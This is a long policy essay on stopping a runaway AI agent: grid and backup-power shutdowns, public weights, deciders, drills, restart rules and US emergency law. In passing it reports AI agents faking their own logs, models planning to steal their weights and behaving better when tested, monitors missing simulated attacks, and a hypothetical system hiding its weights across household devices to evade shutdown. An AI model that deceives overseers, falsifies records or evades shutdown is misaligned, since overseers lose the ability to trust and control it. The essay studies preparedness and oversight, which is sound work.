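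The analysis also covers only agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent can move faster than people can find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work. So the middle-range scenario, with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, is closer to the best case for an electrical shutdown than to a typical one.

### Backup power

Data centres have batteries and generators so that a power cut doesn't stop them. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

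The largest transfer of this kind on record at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, was on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 am, a transmission line fault disturbed the voltage in the area of Virginia served by the utility Dominion, and about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). This was the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the transfer had nothing to do with AI safety. PJM counts two earlier transfers in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, of about 1,500 megawatts each.

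Grid operators sometimes want data centres to switch from the grid to backup generation. During the heat waves of July 2026, federal orders allowed utilities, as a last resort, to cut supply to data centres that had backup generation, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees grid reliability. S&P Global reports that PJM, a grid operator, can warn large customers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. The industry therefore has a fairly quick procedure for taking a data centre off the grid.

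If an official has a data centre's grid supply cut, its backup generators start, and the data centre operator controls those. An operator that cooperates can switch off the right machines without involving the utility. If the operator refuses, cutting the grid supply could still stop the computers once the generators ran out of fuel, but data centres commonly store enough for a day or more, and the agent needs far less time than that to do harm.

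Disconnecting a very large customer can also disrupt the grid. After the July event, PJM had to lower the system's voltage and took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within the required limits. NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, warned grid operators about such sudden drops in demand in its review of the 2024 event, *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects that mandatory rules will soon require data centres to stay connected through brief faults. Those rules need not prevent a deliberate disconnection, but a utility would want to plan one with the grid operator, which would take time.

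### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Once people have downloaded them, no single party, including the developer, can switch the model off. The third step of the Brown ladder then fails permanently, because copies are running on machines the developer does not control. The same problem would arise if a thief distributed stolen weights.

Officials could still ask a site that hosts the model file to take it down, which would stop new downloads from that site. They could also ask cloud companies to suspend customers known to be running the model. But if 50,000 people had downloaded the file and 99% of them obeyed an order to delete it, 500 copies would remain, and the people who kept them would probably include those the order was mainly aimed at.

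Stopping one agent that runs on a public model is easier, because a court can order the owner of its machines to switch them off, as in the Brown scenario. But officials can't recall the model to prevent other copies from behaving the same way.

A recall would also hurt people who use the model for good reasons. If someone had disabled downloadable models everywhere in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team would have lost its best tool for analysing the attack.

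One proposal would put the switch in the chips instead. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 design from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that need a valid licence to operate. The licence issuer could stop the chips regardless of which model they were running. The think tank says that existing versions of this technology would need to be harder to get around, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use without the mechanism would presumably keep working. The issuer would also have a great deal of power over everyone else's computers, which would give many governments a reason to refuse.

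In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three ways to fight a catastrophic AI that had spread around the world: setting off nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools against it. He found that the first two would be enormously damaging and hard to make effective, and that the third was speculative. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

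Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so the last good opportunity to prevent an emergency is before the developer publishes them. This is a reason to test such models more thoroughly than ones the developer can withdraw, though not necessarily to keep every model private.

### What else stops

Broader measures affect more bystanders. In the Brown scenario, switching off the firm's machines harms mainly the firm, while closing the data centre could disrupt another tenant's payroll or cut off a hospital's patient records. The agent's victims already include hospitals, so a clumsy response could harm the same patients again.

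Shutting down a popular model would spread the damage much further. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is becoming essential to running energy grids, transport and communications networks. They expect it to replace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in. They write that a model failure at a bank may give a customer a needless fraud alert, but a failure in a utility's control system could cut off power or water. The paper is about unintentional failures, but a deliberate shutdown would look much the same to a utility that had no warning.

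Data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications, and those services can in turn depend on AI. If a grid operator relied on a model to balance supply and demand, switching it off might cause a blackout and make the rest of the emergency harder to manage.

A shutdown could do more harm than the withdrawal of Anthropic's models did in June 2026, because Fable 5 was too new for many hospitals or utilities to depend on it. A model that thousands of organisations had built into their work over a year would be far harder to do without.

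### Fallbacks

If a hospital's AI model is shut down, the hospital could use an older version, switch to a competitor's product or have its staff do the work by hand. Each option can have a problem that nobody notices until the hospital tries to use it. The older version may share the fault that led to the shutdown, the competitor's product may run on the same underlying model, and the staff may be out of practice.

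Good fallbacks also make it easier to justify an early shutdown. In the earlier example, a shutdown that cost $200 million was worthwhile once the chance of a real emergency passed 4%. If fallbacks reduced the cost to $50 million, the threshold would drop to 1%. A regulator that required hospitals and utilities to keep a working alternative would therefore help both patients and whoever later had to decide on a shutdown.

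### Partial measures

A developer can often disable the dangerous part of a service and leave the rest running. If the danger comes from agents running code, the developer could turn off code execution and still let a hospital use the model to summarise patients' notes. It could also stagger the shutdown. Suppose a model has 10,000 business customers, and 300 of them provide essential services. The developer could cut off the other 9,700 at once and give the 300 six hours to switch to a fallback.

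This would require a list of the 300, which could be hard to compile if many of them reach the model through another company's software. Essential customers could register in advance, but someone would have to keep the list up to date and decide what to do if the dangerous agent belonged to a customer on it.

Deployers can prepare narrow measures of their own. Axios reports that MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and block the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true for credentials the product manages, but in the Brown scenario some of the agent's credentials are unrecorded.

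### Rehearsals

Governments have begun to practise the decision. *Infinite Potential*, published by RAND (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), reports the results of four runs of an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, rogue AI agents carried out a global cyberattack, and the participants discussed and recommended a response for the president.

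A drill for carrying out the decision would need different people, such as a developer's on-call engineer, the night manager of a data centre, a judge's clerk and someone from a hospital that uses the model. They would find out whether the phone numbers worked and how long each step took. They could also switch a model off for an hour, on a quiet day and with notice, to see which services failed. Hospitals already do something similar when they practise working on paper in case their record systems go down. Companies would lose some money and might discover embarrassing problems, which is presumably why a law would have to require the drills.

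### What the developer can still stop

Most of these obstacles arise only when the model runs somewhere the developer can't reach. In the known OpenAI incidents of 2026, the models ran on systems OpenAI controlled, even while their agents were inside other organisations' networks. An agent needs its model to choose each new action, so halting inference stops the agent, although programs it has left on other machines may keep running.

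A developer's ability to stop its own model is of little use if the developer doesn't notice a problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, for a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitors missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results don't measure how often monitors miss ordinary misbehaviour, but they are still a poor basis for relying on the developer to raise the alarm.

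The developer may also be unwilling to shut a system down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies don't like turning off systems that earn them money. It says that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed. OpenAI's decisions to continue testing last summer fit this pattern, even though the tests earned nothing.

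Both problems delay the decision to stop. Outsiders can help by passing on what victims have seen and by getting a court order if the company refuses. Most plausible near-term incidents will probably still involve a frontier model on servers its developer controls. An official who could reach the developer's engineers at any hour, with evidence they could check against their own logs, would have a good chance of stopping the agent without calling a utility.

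## Which institution should make and manage the decision?

An official who can reach a developer's engineers at night still needs the authority to tell them what to do. *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats stopping an AI system as more a problem of regulatory design than of engineering. Someone has to decide who may halt a system, what evidence they need, whose knowledge counts, and who is accountable for a stop that fails, comes too late or should not have happened. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every workable arrangement needs "identifiable people with defined authority to act". It also argues that companies, investors and countries now interact in ways that leave nobody in a position to refuse.

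### Six possible deciders

The judgements in this table are rough, and the speeds assume that somebody has already noticed the problem.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Resistance to abuse | Accountability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single minister or secretary | Hours | Depends on staff | Weak against political pressure | Clear |
| An interagency committee | Most of a day | Broad | Fair, since members can object | Blurred |
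| An independent expert agency | Hours, if staff are on duty | Strong, if it has the money | Better against politicians than against industry | Fairly clear |
| A company officer with a legal duty | Minutes | Best on the company's own system | Weak against commercial pressure | Clear, if the law names the officer |
| Two bodies that must both agree | As slow as the slower one | Combined | Strong against wrongful stops | Each can blame the other |
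| A standing automatic rule | Seconds | Fixed in advance | Strong on the night, weaker when people set the threshold | Falls on whoever set the threshold |

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to a single secretary, and Sobel's British clause is similar. One official can decide as soon as they have been briefed, and everyone knows afterwards who made the decision. But a minister's party, boss or quarrel with one of the companies could influence that decision. Some people suspected retaliation after Lutnick signed the June letter to Anthropic, and a minister who acts alone will have trouble disproving such a suspicion.

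A committee makes such a grudge harder to act on, and its members together know more about what a shutdown would disrupt. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends something close to this design, a working group on AI and national security led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The group would coordinate agencies and draft options, but it would not order shutdowns.

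The same report recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, lead work on AI risks across agencies. CAISI has the right kind of expertise, but it isn't independent because it belongs to the Commerce Department. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better model because its commissioners serve fixed terms and it can order a reactor to shut down immediately. But President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in 2025, so fixed terms protect commissioners less than they seem to.

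Nuclear plants also have the closest equivalent to a company officer with a duty to stop. The senior operator on shift holds a personal licence from the regulator and can shut down the reactor without asking the owner's executives. *Who Can Say No?* reports that some people in the AI industry would also keep the responsibility inside companies, with independent evaluators questioning the companies as financial auditors do. A legal duty would go further, because an officer who ignored strong evidence would be breaking the law. The company would still pay the officer's salary, so the law would need to forbid it from punishing the officer for a stop made in good faith.

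Nobody prominent seems to have proposed that two bodies must agree before an AI shutdown, but American banking law has a similar rule. Before the government can protect all the depositors of a failed bank, the boards of the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer must each approve by a two-thirds vote, and the treasury secretary must agree. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, California's regulator closed it alone on a Friday, and all three approved the protection over the weekend.

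Suppose each of two bodies would stop 80% of real emergencies in time, but would also order a needless stop in 10% of false alarms. If both must agree, they would stop 64% of real emergencies and order a needless stop in 1% of false alarms. If either may act alone, those figures rise to 96% and 19%. This calculation assumes that the two bodies' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely when both rely on the same evidence. Still, the results suggest letting either body order a pause that would do little harm, and requiring agreement for more disruptive steps, such as closing a data centre that houses other people's servers.

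Gruetzemacher favours standing rules for accidents. Such a rule is hard to abuse during an emergency because nobody chooses the target. Any abuse would happen earlier, when a company lobbies for a threshold that its own product will never reach.

### One night, three deciders

At 1 am on a Sunday, a payments company tells CISA that an AI agent is copying its customers' records. The traces point to a model that 4,000 businesses use, including 40 hospitals. The developer finds matching traffic, but it could come from a security test that one of the developer's customers authorised. There is perhaps a 20% chance the agent is out of control. The developer plans to go public on Tuesday.

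**A company officer** with a legal duty reads the logs herself and suspends one customer's account at 2:10 am. By then the agent has taken 840 actions since the call, at the earlier pace of one every five seconds. Stopping the whole model could spoil the share sale, so she probably won't do that without more evidence. If the agent is using several accounts, suspending only one was the wrong decision.

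**A secretary** gets the call at 3 am. He can't see the logs, and the two companies disagree about what is happening. At 5 am, after the agent has taken 2,880 actions, he orders the entire model offline because he can't be sure a narrower order would cover the agent. The hospitals lose the model without warning. If the alarm turns out to be false, the developer will ask whether he has ties to a competitor.

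**A committee** meets at 8 am. The health department raises the problem of the hospitals, the military says it uses the model too, and an intelligence official suspects a foreign government. At 11 am they agree to suspend every account that shares credentials with the first one, and to give any affected hospital time to switch to a fallback. Their order is the best of the three, but by then the agent has taken 7,200 actions.

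It would make sense to use all three in turn. The officer could pause the account at once, the secretary could confirm or widen the pause within a day, and the committee could decide on anything longer. The law would have to set when each handover happens, or the officer might wait for the secretary while the secretary waited for the committee.

### What governments have rehearsed

CISA's partnership with industry held an exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, as is usual. SecurityWeek reported that participants assessed their response procedures and how well agencies, companies and foreign partners shared information. CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense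 Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* confirms that the agency has held two exercises. Both dealt with AI security incidents, which probably means attacks on AI companies rather than a model escaping from one.

We know much more about three European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable downloadable model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

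Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to trust its developer. They were also reluctant to act against a company their own government had backed, because that meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The single-minister design has this problem even if the minister holds no personal grudges, because the minister who can stop a model may belong to the government that paid for it.

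RAND's American exercise tested a committee by having participants play senior members of the National Security Council. Smith and colleagues recruited serving officials and former deputy secretaries, among others. When the game began, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

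The committee's response depended on whom it blamed. If China had launched the attack, participants wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly, and they could hardly do both. They then looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. A president could approve such measures in advance, so that a committee could order them even if it disagreed about the cause.

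They also found that they had no plan for identifying and shutting down infected systems, no communications they could be sure the agents hadn't compromised, and no private channel for discussing rogue AI with Beijing. In the two rounds that discussed the public's role, the participants couldn't agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

The scenario was extreme, and a two-hour discussion can't show how long a real committee would take. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a Canadian exercise in which a think tank and the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet spent a full day on possible futures for AI, which was closer to forecasting than to a drill.

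### Preparing before the alarm

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of what a government would need to handle an AI emergency. They imagined a company losing control of an AI that was doing its own AI research, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and someone using a downloadable model to make a biological weapon. Then they looked for what could stop a warning from being acted on. A worried employee may not know whom to call, and the official who answers may not know whom to tell. A senior official may not understand why a model that is good at AI research is dangerous.

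They recommended an AI emergency preparedness office, a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with developers' employees, and government auditors inside the companies. The office would write plans with clear triggers, rehearse them and alert the president in an emergency. In the first 48 hours of the runaway-research scenario, the government would halt work on the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. They thought the United States would then probably nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with China. The shutdown bills now in Congress would allow much less than that.

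Some of this has happened. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that governments have set up AI safety institutes, required reports of serious incidents, and updated their risk registers and response plans. Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though at the companies' invitation. But the Trump administration has rescinded President Biden's AI order, which contained the federal reporting rules that Wasil and colleagues wanted to strengthen.

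RAND's July 2025 recommendations cover many of the same topics. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, standardise the tests, and share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. They recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and give employees a protected way to raise concerns. They also want government departments, safety institutes and companies to coordinate better, including across borders, and developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

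The advice to practise looks especially good after June 2026, when an alert at OpenAI reached the right people and they let the run continue. A drill might have exposed that weakness before a real alert did. But the recommendations mostly cover what each party should prepare, and they don't settle who would order a shutdown when a developer and a government disagree.

CNAS bases its advice on three abilities: knowing what AI systems can do, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents. Officials would draft contingency plans for particular risks so they could act faster, and would report regularly to Congress. The White House science office would also plan how to make companies share information and submit to tests if voluntary cooperation failed. For incidents, CISA would update its playbooks with help from AI companies, government and industry would hold regular exercises, and each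 incident would be reviewed afterwards.

CNAS presents all this as a way to protect innovation, because a disaster could provoke a backlash like the ones that held back nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The industry seems to share the worry. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports on its preparations for the worst case.

The weak point in CNAS's design is its divided leadership. CAISI would lead on AI risks, two White House bodies would share the working group, and CISA would keep the incident playbooks. That may work well for planning, but in an emergency one of them has to be in charge. Funding is another difficulty. CAISI had between $10 million and $20 million in 2025, while Britain's equivalent was due to receive $88 million for 2026. CNAS suggested about $59 million a year. In June 2026 the administration chose agencies other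 than CAISI to set up its classified cyber tests.

Stix and colleagues explain why such planning can never be finished. They expect competition to push people into giving AI systems more and more access, until some system could cause a loss of control if anything triggered it. Even if researchers solved misalignment, an ordinary malfunction could still be the trigger. Society would then have to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" through threat modelling, policies on acceptable uses, broad emergency plans that are easy to activate, testing, technical controls and constant monitoring. They leave others to work out fully how to do this.

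They compare each deployment in that state to rolling dice. If every new use of a system carried a one in 1,000 chance of starting a loss of control, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new uses would start one would be about 63%. An office that reviewed a system only once, when approving it, would miss nearly all of that risk, so the office would need to review the system again whenever it got new permissions.

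It is less clear what the plans should contain. Wasil and colleagues wanted plans for specific scenarios, but *Capability-Based Planning* argues that even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as predicted, and that what a government builds for one scenario rarely works well in another. It recommends that governments build abilities useful in many emergencies and adjust them as events unfold, as Dutch flood planners do. The RAND exercise supports this, since its participants looked for measures that didn't depend on the cause of the emergency. Scenarios are still a good way to find out which abilities are missing.

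### Gruetzemacher's ladder

Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of measures against a hostile system, from isolating one machine to cutting the power, with each step needing approval from a higher level of government than the last. Responders would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit-breakers that leave the system disconnected if the breakers themselves fail.

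Action at the top of the ladder would need the highest political approval and extremely strong evidence, because shutting down power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher admits that such evidence may not arrive quickly. He also raises the possibility of a default shutdown if nobody can reach the people in charge, though a mistake in that rule could cause severe harm.

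He suggests that a measure becomes justified once the incident has done about as much damage as the measure would. This simple rule may lead officials to act too late. Suppose an agent has caused $10 million in damage, the total doubles every day, and shutting down the networks it uses would cost $10 billion. An official who followed this rule would wait ten days, and by the eleventh the damage would have reached $20 billion. It is better to count the harm still to come, as in the earlier rule for acting.

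Climbing step by step also takes time that responders may not have. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on machines that people can identify. A cautious official could use up that period on the lower steps. The framework leaves out detection and verification, so it doesn't explain how responders would know whether they faced an accident or an adversary.

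The other half of the framework is resilience, which means making the world easier to defend and a shutdown easier to survive. Robots could be built to need regular permission from human-controlled equipment to keep working, and power stations could have physical off switches that no hacker could bypass. Stocks of food and medicine would help people through a long outage, which would make leaders more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher thinks building resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. That seems right for food stocks, but rebuilding power stations and robots would be very expensive, and he says it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

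### What other emergency systems can lend

Most of these proposals borrow from fields with more experience of handling emergencies. Fire services in California developed the incident command system after a disastrous fire season in 1970, when agencies struggled to work together. Under this system, one commander runs the response, each person reports to one supervisor, and all the agencies use the same terms. A developer, a cloud company and three government departments could use the same arrangement to respond to an AI emergency.

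But fire commanders mostly direct crews that exist to fight fires, and anyone can see roughly where the fire is. In an AI emergency, the equipment belongs to private companies, some of which may not accept that there is an emergency. Cyber responders already face these problems. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg et al., 2022) explains that their methods grew out of responses to natural hazards. But they find it harder than natural-hazard responders do to tell the early stages of a major incident from an ordinary one, and they have to deal with a wide range of organisations.

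Gruetzemacher's sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery closely follows the standard cycle for cyber incidents. Cybersecurity is probably the best comparison available, and it would have worked well at Hugging Face. It fits less well inside an AI developer, which may want to keep the model that caused the trouble, whereas a hacked company wants the hackers out. Somani and colleagues also warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain an AI system.

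Wasil and colleagues borrow from nuclear safety the idea of a resident inspector, a government employee who works at the plant every day. Gruetzemacher cites the automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors as a model for circuit-breakers. However, a reactor stays in one place, and its designers know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous. Nobody can yet name a comparable measurement for an AI agent, so an inspector at an AI developer would have to rely far more on judgement.

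The most useful practice to borrow from aviation is independent investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes while a separate agency regulates airlines, so the board can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. CNAS asks for a review after each AI incident, but the value of that review would depend on who conducted it. OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, which an airline could not do after a crash.

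AI investigators would need a legal right to records. Even with that right, their job would be harder than an air crash investigator's. Unlike a flight recorder, an AI agent may produce false records to mislead people, and OpenAI's agents faked some of their own logs. An agent may also have left copies running, so the incident may not be over when investigators arrive, as an air crash is.

### Who may switch it back on?

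Few proposals specify who may lift a shutdown order, or on what evidence. Gruetzemacher gives more detail than most, arguing that responders must remove the threat before they lift the containment, or they will face the same threat again. After an accident, this could be as easy as disabling whatever let the agents coordinate. Systems would then restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis.

An adversarial system is much harder to clear. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has split its weights among thousands of household devices and left behind a small program that reads the news and reassembles the model when it finds reports that governments are relaxing their restrictions. No current system is known to have done this. If one did, weeks without activity after a shutdown would be poor evidence of safety, and people might have to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected.

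Aviation has a precedent for less extreme cases. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and lifted the order 20 months later. They published the requirements for returning the planes to service, which included installing new software, retraining pilots and test-flying each plane. Other countries made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023. An AI model that several governments had stopped could also return at different times in different countries.

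Regulators can examine the company as well as the machine. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked whether the owner's attitude to safety had improved before allowing it to restart. If an outside reviewer had asked OpenAI's leaders in early July 2026 to explain what their agents had been doing, that might have stopped the company from restarting its tests.

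The developer shouldn't decide alone whether to restart the system, because it loses money every day the system is off. The official who ordered the stop isn't ideal either, because restarting quickly may look like admitting a mistake and the official will be blamed if something goes wrong again. An expert agency would be better placed to judge the evidence, but the original official should also have to agree during the first few weeks. Requiring two approvals does less harm for a restart than for a stop, because delaying a restart doesn't give the agent time to act. Gruetzemacher recommends a version of this for power stations, requiring two people to identify themselves in person before a restart.

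The developer should have to show what went wrong, account for every running copy and stolen credential, and let someone else test the repair. Good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of safety than a successful test flight is for an aircraft, since some models behave better when they detect a test. Limits on what the system can access count for more than good test results. After a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, it would be fair to make the government show why the system should stay off, so that an unjustifiable order doesn't continue indefinitely.

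A gradual restart is likely to reveal a remaining fault only if it includes enough customers for long enough. Suppose a model has 10,000 customers, and a remaining fault would appear on average once in every 2,000 days of use by a single customer. Restoring 100 customers for one day would reveal the fault only about 5% of the time. Restoring 1,000 customers for two days would reveal it about 63% of the time. The agency would have to weigh the risk of missing the fault against the risk of exposing more people to it, and it should start with customers who can manage without the model if it has to be shut down again.

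## What legal limits apply to emergency action by the state?

A company that thinks the government had no right to switch off its model, or has kept it off for too long, can go to court. In the United States, the judge would normally start by asking where the official's power came from. The leading case on that question is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), which concerned President Truman's seizure of steel mills. If a statute or the Constitution did grant the power, the company could still argue that the order violated its rights or those of its users.

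### The steel seizure

In April 1952, American steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared that troops fighting in the Korean War would run short of weapons. On 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The owners sued. According to Justice Hugo Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), they argued that the order amounted to lawmaking, which belongs to Congress. The government replied that Truman had acted to avert a national catastrophe.

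The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Black wrote that the power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize businesses during labour disputes and decided against it. Justice Harold Burton pointed out in his concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* that Congress had provided at least two other procedures instead.

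Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, and he began by admitting that broad, undefined presidential powers have practical advantages as well as grave dangers. He then described three situations:

- **Congress has authorised the action**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenge will usually fail.
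- **Congress has said nothing.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on events more than on legal theory.
- **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is at its lowest, because he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson thought the steel seizure conflicted with what Congress wanted.

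### A shutdown order with no statute behind it

Suppose the president orders an American developer to switch off a model, citing only the Constitution as authority. The government would argue that Congress has said nothing about AI shutdowns, and that pausing software for a few days is milder than taking over an industry. It could also cite a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a presidential order suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran. No statute authorised that order, but the Court thought Congress had accepted such actions.

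The company would answer that Congress has acted, passing several emergency laws that affect AI companies and limiting each of them, for example to transactions with a foreign interest or to threats against the grid. A president who ignored those limits would be defying Congress, as Truman did. Jackson also wrote that being commander in chief of the armed forces doesn't put a president in command of the country's industries.

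The company would probably win in court unless an attack was under way. If the model were breaking into military networks, the president could claim a constitutional duty to defend the country, and few judges would want to stop him during the attack. The shutdown bills now in Congress don't help either side much, because a bill still in committee isn't a decision by Congress.

If the AI Kill Switch Act passed, an order issued after a covered incident would have congressional authorization. But a president who acted before any incident would exceed a limit Congress had set and be in a weaker legal position than today.

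### Emergencies that do not end

Presidents more often declare a national emergency and then use powers that Congress has written into other laws. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure but doesn't define an emergency. The president issues a proclamation, names the statutes he intends to use, and informs Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which requires only a brief written notice.

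Congress can end a national emergency by enacting a joint resolution, according to the National Emergencies Act, as reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. But the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone votes, 34 of the 100 senators are enough to keep an emergency going. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and both times it failed to override his veto.

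The act also provides for a review every six months. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that the text suggests Congress would vote each time, but that in practice both chambers treat the vote as optional.

More than 40 US national emergencies are in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis, and it was still in force when the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) appeared in June. Emergencies that rely on IEEPA, the main sanctions law, often last nearly a decade.

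Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, expects AI to make this worse. Presidents' emergency powers used to be limited because wars ended and crises passed, but hostile states with AI could pose a threat that never recedes. He imagines an AI attack on the power grid that ends within 48 hours, while the surveillance set up in response stays in place. An emergency order to shut down an AI system might also persist, with officials renewing it each year because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it.

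### The tariff ruling

Rozenshtein also argues that courts usually defer once a president invokes an emergency. Four months later, the U.S. Supreme Court did not defer in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine justices held that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. It lets a president "regulate" imports, but Congress has never used that word to mean "tax".

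Three of the six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the "major questions doctrine", which requires the government to have clear permission from Congress for actions of extraordinary economic or political importance. They refused to make an exception for emergency laws and quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so the passage on emergencies isn't binding precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

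Under the ruling, a president can still use IEEPA to block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, so he could try to cut off an AI agent that a foreign government controls. The act's exemption for "informational materials", which led two federal judges to block a ban on TikTok in 2020, might still stand in his way. The ruling makes it much harder to justify emergency orders with inventive readings of old statutes. A president who claimed that a 1934 law on radio navigation lets him close data centres would have to persuade justices who had just refused to read a power to tax into the word "regulate". He would have a better chance if he could tie the order to defence. Roberts stressed that the Constitution gives tariffs to Congress alone, whereas the president has some foreign-affairs powers of his own.

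An article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggests that judges have become warier because emergency powers, which used to fall mostly on foreigners, now also affect American companies that can afford to bring every available argument. Frontier developers can afford to do so, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to comply. When Anthropic lost two models in June, the lawsuit came from a small customer.

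Even a successful challenge can be slow. Truman's seizure lasted 55 days, although a trial judge had ruled against it after three weeks. The lower courts paused their own rulings on the tariffs, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled, more than a year after the first tariffs.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. In an emergency, the hearing can come later. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials halt dangerous surface mining immediately and let mine owners request relief and get an answer within five days. That decision is probably the government's best precedent for an AI shutdown.

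A company challenging an emergency order would rely on the Ralls case. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned firm, to give up its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Under that rule, the June letter to Anthropic looks vulnerable, since by the company's account it gave no specifics. Jackson made a similar complaint about Truman's order, quoted in Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the people affected "cannot learn the limit of their rights".

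Users have a weaker claim to a hearing. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the government was acting against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. A hospital that lost its AI model would probably have no right to a hearing either.

### Compensation

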